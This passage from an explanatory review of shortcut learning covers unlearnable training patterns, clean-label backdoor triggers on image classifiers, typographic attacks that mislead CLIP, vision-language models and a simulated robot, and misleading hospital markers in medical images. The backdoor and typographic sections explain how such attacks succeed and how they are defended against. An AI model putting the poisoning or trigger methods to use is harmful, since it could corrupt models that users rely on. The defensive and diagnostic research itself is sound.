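The evidence is uneven, though. The 70.0% figure is for patterns made in the same way as hostile changes to images, which contain features that networks use to recognise real objects. A network could have learned some of those features from the patterns instead of the photographs. Random noise and autoregressive patterns contain no such features, so the results with them are better evidence that the networks learned about the objects. But the accuracy of those networks peaked in the first few passes, and further training damaged the features. With one error-minimising pattern per class, the best accuracy was slightly below the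 untrained network's. The lowest error on the test images was 2.04, compared with 2.38 for the untrained network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count this as further evidence of useful features, but it is weak evidence because accuracy did not improve.

For the last column, the researchers fitted a linear model to the marked pictures, removed the part of every picture that the model's weights respond to, and trained a new network on what was left. This restored accuracy to about 90% when each class had one pattern. The pictures had therefore still contained the information about the objects, but the networks had failed to learn it while an easier cue was available. The method failed on autoregressive patterns, which a linear model can't find.

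### A trigger on correctly labelled images

In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to a small part of the training data so that the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger appears. In the standard version, the attacker puts the trigger on images of other classes and gives them the chosen label. On CIFAR-10, about 75 such images out of 50,000 are enough. Someone checking the data may notice them, however, because a truck labeled "bird" is plainly wrong.

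Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether the attack still works when every label is correct. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of some training images from one class. Each class had 5,000 training images, and they marked between 20 and all 5,000 in the chosen class. They measured the attack's success rate by adding the pattern to test images of the other nine classes and counting how many the classifier assigned to the chosen class. These are conflict images, so the success rate is the cue-choice rate.

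The attack mostly failed on ordinary images. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. The trigger was visible and appeared only on images with the target label, but the network could already classify these images by what they showed.

The researchers then altered the marked images slightly, so that they were harder for a network to classify but a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes, and it rose as the images became harder to classify. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed the same, so a standard test would not have revealed the trigger.

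Turner and colleagues also tracked the error on 300 marked images of cars during training. With the trigger in place, the error was about as low as on ordinary training images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the error stayed high throughout. The network was classifying these images mainly by the trigger, although it classified most ordinary test images correctly.

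Making the marked images harder to classify helps the attack only up to a point. When the researchers degraded the images so much that little of the object remained, the attack stopped working. They suggest that when the trigger has almost no object evidence to compete with in training, the model can get the right answer with only a weak response to it, and that this response is then too weak to override a clear object in a conflict test.

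The results from altered images don't show whether the trigger works better because the images are harder or because of something else about the alteration. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tested images that were hard without being altered, and a trigger on those images succeeded more often than one on randomly chosen images of the same class. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) also attributes the effect to difficulty, explaining that networks learn the trigger as a way around the difficulty of the image. This explanation seems to apply to text as well. According to *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), a model is less likely to associate a trigger with a label that the rest of the text already fits.

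### A cue needs errors to correct

The way training adjusts weights explains why difficulty matters. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of a training image. With the usual measure of error, the image pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength of

1 − *p*.

This push reaches every weight that can raise the score, including weights that respond to the trigger. For an easy image, where the object alone brings *p* to 0.99, the push is 0.01. For a hard image, where the object brings *p* only to 0.30, the push is 0.70, or 70 times as strong. So 75 hard images push as much as 5,250 easy ones, which is more training images than CIFAR-10 has in any class. Real values of *p* change throughout training, so these numbers only illustrate how a few dozen hard images can together push harder than a thousand easy ones.

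The same rule explains why the faint patterns work on easy photographs. At the start of training, the network can't yet recognise any object, so *p* is about 0.10 even for photographs that a person finds easy, and the push is strong. Learning either the pattern or the object would reduce the error, but the network learns the pattern first because it is simpler. Once the pattern has brought *p* close to 1, there is almost no push left to learn the object.

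In a backdoor attack, most training images have no trigger. The network can reduce its error on those images only by learning the objects, and what it learns also works for the easy images that have the trigger. By the time it could learn the trigger, little error is left for the trigger to correct.

If this is right, faint patterns should lose most of their effect when some images are left unmarked. Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and one pattern per class.

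| Share of images with a pattern | Trained on all images | Trained only on the unmarked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | – |
| 20% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 16.42% | – |

Including 10,000 unmarked images in the training set raised the network's accuracy from 16% to 87%. The network still learned little from the marked images. Adding 40,000 of them to the 10,000 unmarked ones raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, whereas the same 40,000 without patterns would have raised it by 10.7.

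All of these tests use images without a pattern, so they don't show what the network does when a pattern is present. A network trained on the 80% mixture might recognise objects well in clean images and still follow a pattern that belongs to the wrong class. Park and colleagues' classifiers did something similar at a reliability of 0.75. A missing texture lowered their accuracy only slightly, but a wrong one often caused errors.

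One recent result conflicts with the table. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that training on the clean half of a dataset gave 91.16% accuracy, and that adding unlearnable images reduced it to 69.68%. Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, so these images were presumably meant to make the classes overlap. They might lower accuracy more by misleading the classifier than by giving it a shortcut, which would explain why clean images don't cancel the effect.

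Accuracy on clean images depends on how the unmarked training images are spread over the classes. When Yu and colleagues put synthetic patterns on every training image of one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine clean, accuracy on clean images was 2.7% for the marked class and 94.7% for the rest. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same split with newer patterns. The network learned to recognise nine kinds of object from clean images, but every training image of the tenth had a pattern on it.

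When Turner and colleagues put a backdoor trigger on all 5,000 training images of a class, the network relied on it completely and misclassified images of that class whenever the trigger was missing. The backdoor had turned that class into unlearnable data, because the network learned the trigger instead of the object. A designer who adds a helpful sticker to every training picture of a class creates the same situation by accident.

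A network can still use features learned from unmarked classes to recognize similarities within marked ones. Huang and colleagues marked all the face photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The network named those 50 people correctly in 16% of clean pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it was still good at judging whether two pictures of people in the marked group showed the same person, because it had learned facial features from everyone else's pictures.

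### Pretrained networks

A network that has learned object features on another dataset should rely less on a hidden pattern. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on marked CIFAR-10 images. Park and colleagues' experiments had left out this common practice. With Huang and colleagues' patterns, the network scored 61.8% on clean images, compared with 84.1% after training on clean images. A network trained from scratch on marked images scored 16.4%.

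The 16.4% is probably not from a new experiment, since Li and colleagues' figures for all four networks trained from scratch match Huang and colleagues' to two decimal places. Li and colleagues' own control is more convincing. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on clean images fell steadily.

Some patterns still worked on pretrained networks. Across six older methods, the pretrained ResNet-18 scored between 23.2% and 82.7%. Li and colleagues then designed new patterns against pretrained networks, which lowered the score to 14.4%. They optimised each class's pattern so that adding it to an image of another class would make the network predict the pattern's class. In effect, they were optimising it to win a conflict test, as the makers of adversarial patches do. A network that already recognises objects may gain little from a cue that merely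 agrees with the object, but it can still come to rely on one strong enough to override the object.

Changing the training pictures can also weaken a hidden cue. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a network trained on pictures with Huang and colleagues' patterns scored 24.8%. The score rose to 89.2% when Liu and colleagues converted some of the training pictures to grey, as high as with clean pictures treated the same way. The patterns evidently depended on colour, while the objects were mostly recognisable without it.

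Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, used a program to search for the alterations that most raise the error of a network that has learned the pattern. This restored accuracy to 80.0%. Choosing alterations at random gave 77.3%, so most of the recovery didn't depend on the search. Adversarial training had already done better on similar patterns, reaching about 85.6% in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

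The protection may also cover only the task the pattern was designed for. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that marked images still worked well for training a network to divide a scene into its parts. A pattern that reveals one label for the whole image may do little to reduce the error on a task that needs an answer for every pixel.

Removing a trigger from a network that has already learned it is less dependable. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 removal methods against eight kinds of attack in 122,236 experiments. Many methods gave some protection, but results varied widely between settings, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones.

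## Written words and the CLIP model

A backdoor attacker has to plant a trigger in the training data, but written words are already there because pictures on the web often contain text that matches their captions. A model that learns from captioned pictures can therefore come to treat a word as strong evidence for the thing it names. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

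### How CLIP assigns a label

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a phrase directly. The measure is cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, as Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) recount in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. At each step, the training program takes a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts the weights so that each picture's vector moves closer to its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and the picture gets the label whose phrase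 has the vector most similar to its own. This takes no further training, and anything with a name can be a class.

### A paper label on an apple

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) put a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The news site The Decoder describes two more of their examples. CLIP labelled a dog as a pizza when the picture contained the word "pizza", and a poodle as a piggy bank when it contained several dollar signs. Unlike adversarial patches, these cues were not optimised to fool the model.

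Goh and colleagues suggested that the cause might be units inside CLIP that respond to a concept both as an image and as text. One such unit responds to piggy banks and dollar signs.

Training on captions probably explains why these units exist. The caption for a photo of a cereal box often repeats the brand name on the box. In a large batch, that name identifies the right caption far better than the box's shape, so training rewards reading it. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that half the pictures in LAION-2B, a public dataset behind many CLIP-style models, contain text. The estimate doesn't cover how often the captions repeat that text, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

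The apple example is also a single picture, tested with a limited set of labels. A label such as "an apple with a piece of paper that says iPod" might have scored higher than either "iPod" or "Granny Smith". The wrong answer therefore doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the apple.

### A conflict test with sticky notes

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built a much larger conflict test. Nine people wrote English words on sticky notes, put each note beside an unrelated object and photographed the pair with their phones in homes, shops and streets. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. One shows a clock next to a note with the word "taxi" on it.

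The researchers also made two altered versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the object beside a blank note as a control. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a computer font.

The models had to choose between two labels, the object's name and the word on the note, so conflict accuracy and the cue-choice rate add up to 100%, and random guessing would score 50%. This setup can't record an answer that matches neither the object nor the word. When Wang and colleagues added words to ImageNet pictures, a noticeable share of CLIP's errors named a third class.

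Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. The computer font lowered it by about 36 points, perhaps because it is easier to read.

| Model | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
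| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

OpenAI's original models did worst. The two in the table scored below 50%, so they followed the note more often than the object. The same network design did much better when trained on different data.

Westerhoff and colleagues also compared ten ViT-B/16 models that differed mainly in their training data, and conflict accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. One comparison among them supports the caption explanation. A model trained on a large pool of web pictures scored 88.7%, while a model trained only on the pictures in that pool whose captions OpenAI's CLIP had rated as a good match scored 71.2%. Since OpenAI's CLIP responds so strongly to text, its selection presumably favours pictures whose captions repeat the words shown in them.

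A weak model may resist a written word only because it can't read it. Training on a larger version of the same dataset lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 68.4% on images where the written word conflicted with the object, which would fit this explanation.

Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. The number of weights in a model made no clear difference. Models that cut the picture into smaller squares generally did worse, possibly because smaller squares preserve more of the handwriting.

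### The attention heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP through which a written word affects the label. They studied versions built on vision transformers. These networks have a token for each square of the picture, plus a *summary token* whose final value becomes the picture's vector. In each layer, several *attention heads* move information between tokens. Each head computes how much the summary token takes from each square.

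The researchers added a wrong class name to ImageNet pictures and fitted two linear models to the summary token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%.

To find the heads responsible, they put text across the bottom two rows of squares in 10,000 photographs. For each head and photograph, they computed

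(attention to the squares with text) / (attention to all squares),

and added up the results for each head. A few heads scored far above the rest, and all of these were in the second half of the network.

A high score shows where a head takes its information from, but not whether that information affects the label. Hufe and colleagues therefore switched heads off, as follows:

1. They ranked all the heads by score.
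2. They set the top head's contribution to the summary token to zero.
3. They left the head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with a wrong word, and otherwise switched it back on.
4. They went on down the ranking until the next head would have brought the loss of ordinary accuracy to one percentage point, or until ten heads in a row had failed to help.

The table gives the results for 100 ImageNet classes. The last column is for a simpler defence, in which software detects the writing and blurs it before CLIP receives the picture.

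| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures, before / after | Wrong word, all heads on | Wrong word, heads off | Wrong word, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% / 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% / 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% / 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% / 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
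| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% / 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads restored 17 to 22 points and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. On three sets of pictures with handwritten notes, the gains were 9 to 31 points. The method also worked on a CLIP model for skin lesions. Misleading words cut its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off its text heads brought accuracy back to 81.4%.

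The main drawback was that the models became worse at reading. Accuracy on a word-recognition test dropped by about 9 to 30 points, and the smallest model fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on the easier version. This matters when text is meant to serve as a boosting signal. For example, a factory that prints part names on its parts to help a CLIP-style classifier would probably lose much of that help along with the vulnerability.

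Blurring the text gave higher accuracy in all five models. It leaves the model unchanged, but the software has to run on every picture, whereas the heads have to be found only once.

### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, described a way to do without them. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who made training patterns with a linear model.)

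They trained a small extra network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they collected the pictures that activate it most and computed the average cosine similarity between those pictures' CLIP vectors. The average is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because the pictures look alike, and low for one that responds to lettering, because the pictures might show a camera lens, a book and a street sign. If the average across a head's features was more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer, the researchers classed it as a text head. They then stopped the summary token from taking any information from the picture's squares through that head.

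A second version of the method adds a strip of text to each picture and measures how much of a feature's activity comes from the strip. Setting its threshold requires a small set of pictures whose words are known to be wrong.

The table averages five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are collections of pictures with misleading words.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
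|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify, as Liu and colleagues re-ran it | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Dyslexify, as originally published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Label-free version | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Version with added text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

Compared with Dyslexify's published results, the label-free version does slightly better on RTA-100, much better on Disentangling and slightly worse on PAINT. Disentangling has fewer than 200 pictures and PAINT has 110, so the size of the label-free version's advantage is uncertain. It does about as well or better without using labels, which is the more useful finding.

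Switching off heads lowered ordinary accuracy more in some models than in others. The largest model lost 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output for a picture was unusually strong. However, they chose the threshold for "unusually strong" by checking accuracy on labelled pictures containing wrong words, so this variant needs labels.

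As a control, they also switched off 20 random sets of heads in each model. The average change in accuracy on pictures with wrong words ranged from −5 to +8 points across the five models, compared with gains of 13 to 23 points from switching off the text heads. Switching off random sets also reduced ordinary accuracy much more. In the largest model, though, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the text heads.

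### Whether CLIP had ignored the object

Switching off heads gives CLIP no new information about the object and doesn't change the weights that recognise objects. If the right label returns, information about the object must have been available inside the network while the word was in the picture, which suggests an override. In the invented classifier from earlier sections, switching off the text heads would be like removing the truck sticker's 6 points and leaving the cat's 4. The comparison is fairly close, because a transformer builds its summary token by adding the contributions of its heads and other parts.

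Recovery alone doesn't show how much information about the object the final vector held when the model followed the word. Later layers respond to what earlier layers have added, so a word could in principle stop later heads from collecting information about the object, leaving little of it in the final vector. Switching off the text heads would then let the later heads collect it again.

The linear models that Hufe and colleagues fitted to the summary token are evidence against the idea that CLIP loses information about the object. Even with the wrong words in the pictures, the object became easier to predict through the layers. This result is an average, so CLIP may still have lost that information in some pictures.

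A wrong word lowered ViT-L's accuracy by 27.9 points. Switching off the heads restored 20.3 of these points, and blurring the text restored 23.2. The 4.6 points that blurring didn't restore were probably lost because the text covered parts of the object and the software missed some of the text.

Wang and colleagues found that adding words caused fewer errors in pictures that CLIP had originally classified with more confidence. This also fits the idea that CLIP's answer depends on whether the word or the object provides stronger evidence.

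### Vision-language models built on such encoders

Many vision-language models pass the output of a CLIP-style encoder to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues gave eleven of them the sticky-note photographs and the same choice of two labels.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
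| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use the same OpenAI encoder, which scores only 33.9% alone. With the largest language model attached, LLaVA named the object in 84.9% of the photographs, so the encoder must still have passed on enough information to identify it. This is more evidence that the word overrides the object. But LLaVA also receives the tokens for the separate squares, so the information may not have come through the summary token.

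A larger language model usually helped, though the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had been less affected by the notes did not clearly help.

Liu and colleagues tested three families of open models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, at three levels of difficulty. Qwen3-VL 8B answered 94.9% of the questions correctly without the text, but only 74.1% with it at the easiest level and 64.5% at the hardest. At the same two levels, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 63.6% and 50.3% for InternVL3.5 8B, and from 94.6% to 49.9% and 46.1% for Gemma 3 12B. In a separate run at the easiest level, Gemma 3 12B gave the answer in the misleading text 48.4% of the time, which accounts for nearly all its errors.

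Switching off text heads improved accuracy much less in these models than in CLIP. Accuracy rose by about one to three points in the Gemma and Qwen models and hardly changed in InternVL. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off a random set of heads worked as well at the two easier levels. These models pass the language model the tokens for all the squares instead of a single summary, which may be why a few heads matter less.

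Other researchers proposed further defences in the summer of 2026, including *QuISE* (2026) and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old, and most of the open models did much worse than they did, so neither group is a good guide to the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### A robot that fetches the wrong thing

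Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested the physical consequences of such an error. In a simulated home, a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface that the robot would come to before the real object.

The robot's own detector doesn't respond to text, so the researchers added CLIP to the robot's software. For each item the detector outlines, CLIP compares the cropped picture with the name of the requested object. If the similarity is above 0.28, the software records the item as the target in a map of the home. In trials without stickers, the requested object scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other items scored 0.17 to 0.25.

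Even without a sticker, the robot usually failed. Iranmanesh and Liu therefore used only the 59 of 1,199 trials in which it had at least carried the object to its destination. With the sticker present, it picked up the wrong item in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). It delivered the wrong item in seven of those 40 trials. In the other 33, it carried the item to the destination but couldn't put it down, just as it had failed to put down the right object before. The rate applies to one simulated robot with an added weakness, so it isn't an estimate for household robots in general.

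In 37 of the 40 trials, the robot picked up the sticker itself. These trials resemble the test view with the object removed, and they show that a word alone can be enough. In the other three, the sticker was partly behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife. Those three are true conflict images, because the crop showed one object and the name of a different one.

The error lasted because the robot stored it in its map. In several trials, the robot registered the sticker, explored for some seconds and then returned to the recorded position without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose running the classifier once more just before the robot grasps anything, but they didn't test this. It might not help much by itself, since the sticker was still in view then and CLIP would probably give the same answer. They also propose distrusting CLIP's answer whenever text-detecting software finds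 writing in the crop. That seems more promising, because similar software found enough of the text in Hufe and colleagues' pictures to restore most of the lost accuracy.

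## Hospital markers and pen marks in medical images

Routine hospital care can add misleading cues to medical images. Radiographers put a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, doctors insert tubes, and surgeons draw on the skin around a mole. These cues can correlate with particular diagnoses because of how hospitals treat patients, so a classifier trained on such images may learn to rely on the tube or the ink instead of signs of disease.

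Most of the studies report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

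The first figure, the combined score, is misleading because it was high largely due to the hospital itself predicting the disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. That ranking can't separate patients within a single hospital, and there the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than within either of its own hospitals.

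A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal letter was a strong cue, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so covering the letter would leave most of the identifying information in place. Using data from one hospital may not help either, because a third network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients with no errors in 6,254 X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

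These identification results show that the cue was available, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it. The Indiana test can't show whether it did, because the patients and labels also differed. Indiana's X-rays all came from outpatients, while many of Mount Sinai's came from people too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases as pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

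Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
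| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is much like Park and colleagues' experiment with textures. As the hospital became a more reliable cue, the ordinary score rose and the score without that cue fell. Every network was tested on the same Indiana X-rays, so differences in patients can't explain the pattern in the last column. But only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

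### Chest drains

A *pneumothorax* is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist reviewing the errors of a DenseNet-121 noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain.

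They found an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The classifier did worst on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there use drains too.

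However, the subgroups contain different people, which could explain some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. Doctors may leave a pneumothorax undrained because it is small, and a small one is harder to see with or without a tube. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers somewhat better evidence that drains affect classifiers' performance. Pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes.

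Newer models show the same pattern, though its size is hard to judge. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and their written reports. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision score. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but it performed close to chance on a general test, so this is weak evidence that it ignores drains.

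Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap when they fitted a new final layer to one of those six models. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. These figures may not be comparable with those from 2019, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain. Everyone in their drain group had a drain, so the drain couldn't help separate patients with pneumothorax from the rest, and a model that relied on it heavily might show no gap. Their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from a program, and three of the five X-rays they inspected had a drain that the program had missed. A conflict test, which compares X-rays with pneumothorax but no drain to X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, would be more informative.

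### The same mole with and without ink

Comparing pictures of the same patient with and without the cue rules out differences between patients as an explanation for the classifier's errors. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) made this comparison for the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink beside them. They also cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. They tested a network that was approved as a medical device in Europe.

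| Picture | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink caused 41 more false alarms on the same moles. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did. They didn't test this or include a neutral control, such as a mark in another colour. But the network missed no melanomas, and it probably would have missed some if the ink had merely confused it.

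An AUC of 0.922 means the moles still largely determined the ranking. Every mole in the marked set had ink beside it, so the ink alone, like the border shared by all classes, couldn't distinguish one mole from another. But the ink raised the scores, and many harmless moles crossed the threshold for a warning. This hardly affects the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Cropping tests the ink's effect less exactly than leaving the ink off. The cropped pictures produced 14 fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed other surroundings and may have made the mole larger in the frame. Comparing only the marked and cropped pictures would have overstated the ink's effect as 55 extra false alarms instead of 41.

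### COVID-19 and swapped markers

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore matched the label perfectly, giving a cue reliability of 1. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers, using positive images from journal figures and websites and negative images from the NIH Clinical Center.

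On X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the classifiers lost about half of their performance. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. These checks rule out the networks' complexity and the labeling of the Spanish X-rays as explanations, but they don't show which cue was responsible.

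The researchers swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured both effects in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of COVID-19.

- The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. That is enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into roughly 50%.
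- The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

None of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from one pair of X-rays and measure the change in the score, not the resulting diagnosis, so we can't infer from them how often a wrong marker would cause an error.

The edges of the image also affected the classifiers' predictions. The shoulders tended to be nearer the top of the picture in positive X-rays, and moving a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. The classifiers may also have used real signs of disease. Another network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive, made the lungs cloudier and also changed the markers and borders.

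Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data, so the classifiers could have gained some of their remaining accuracy there from the same shortcut. A test at an outside hospital can therefore mislead, because accuracy may drop due to different patients or stay high due to a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

Better data collection can remove at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond only to one artefact, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, a classifier could use that artefact as a shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

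### Removing the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a DenseNet-121 on whole chest X-rays, then tested it on X-rays with either the lungs or everything else blacked out. For all five conditions they studied, the network did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. A radiology resident who looked at the X-rays without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present.

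Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. An enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and fluid can collect around their edges. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), cutting X-rays down tightly to the lungs also lowered classification scores, and leaving a wider margin restored part of the loss. But the resident's poor results suggest that the network also used cues a doctor wouldn't. When Sourget and colleagues blacked out a whole rectangle around the lungs, a network trained on those images still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs, compared with 0.72 using only the patient's age, sex and X-ray view.

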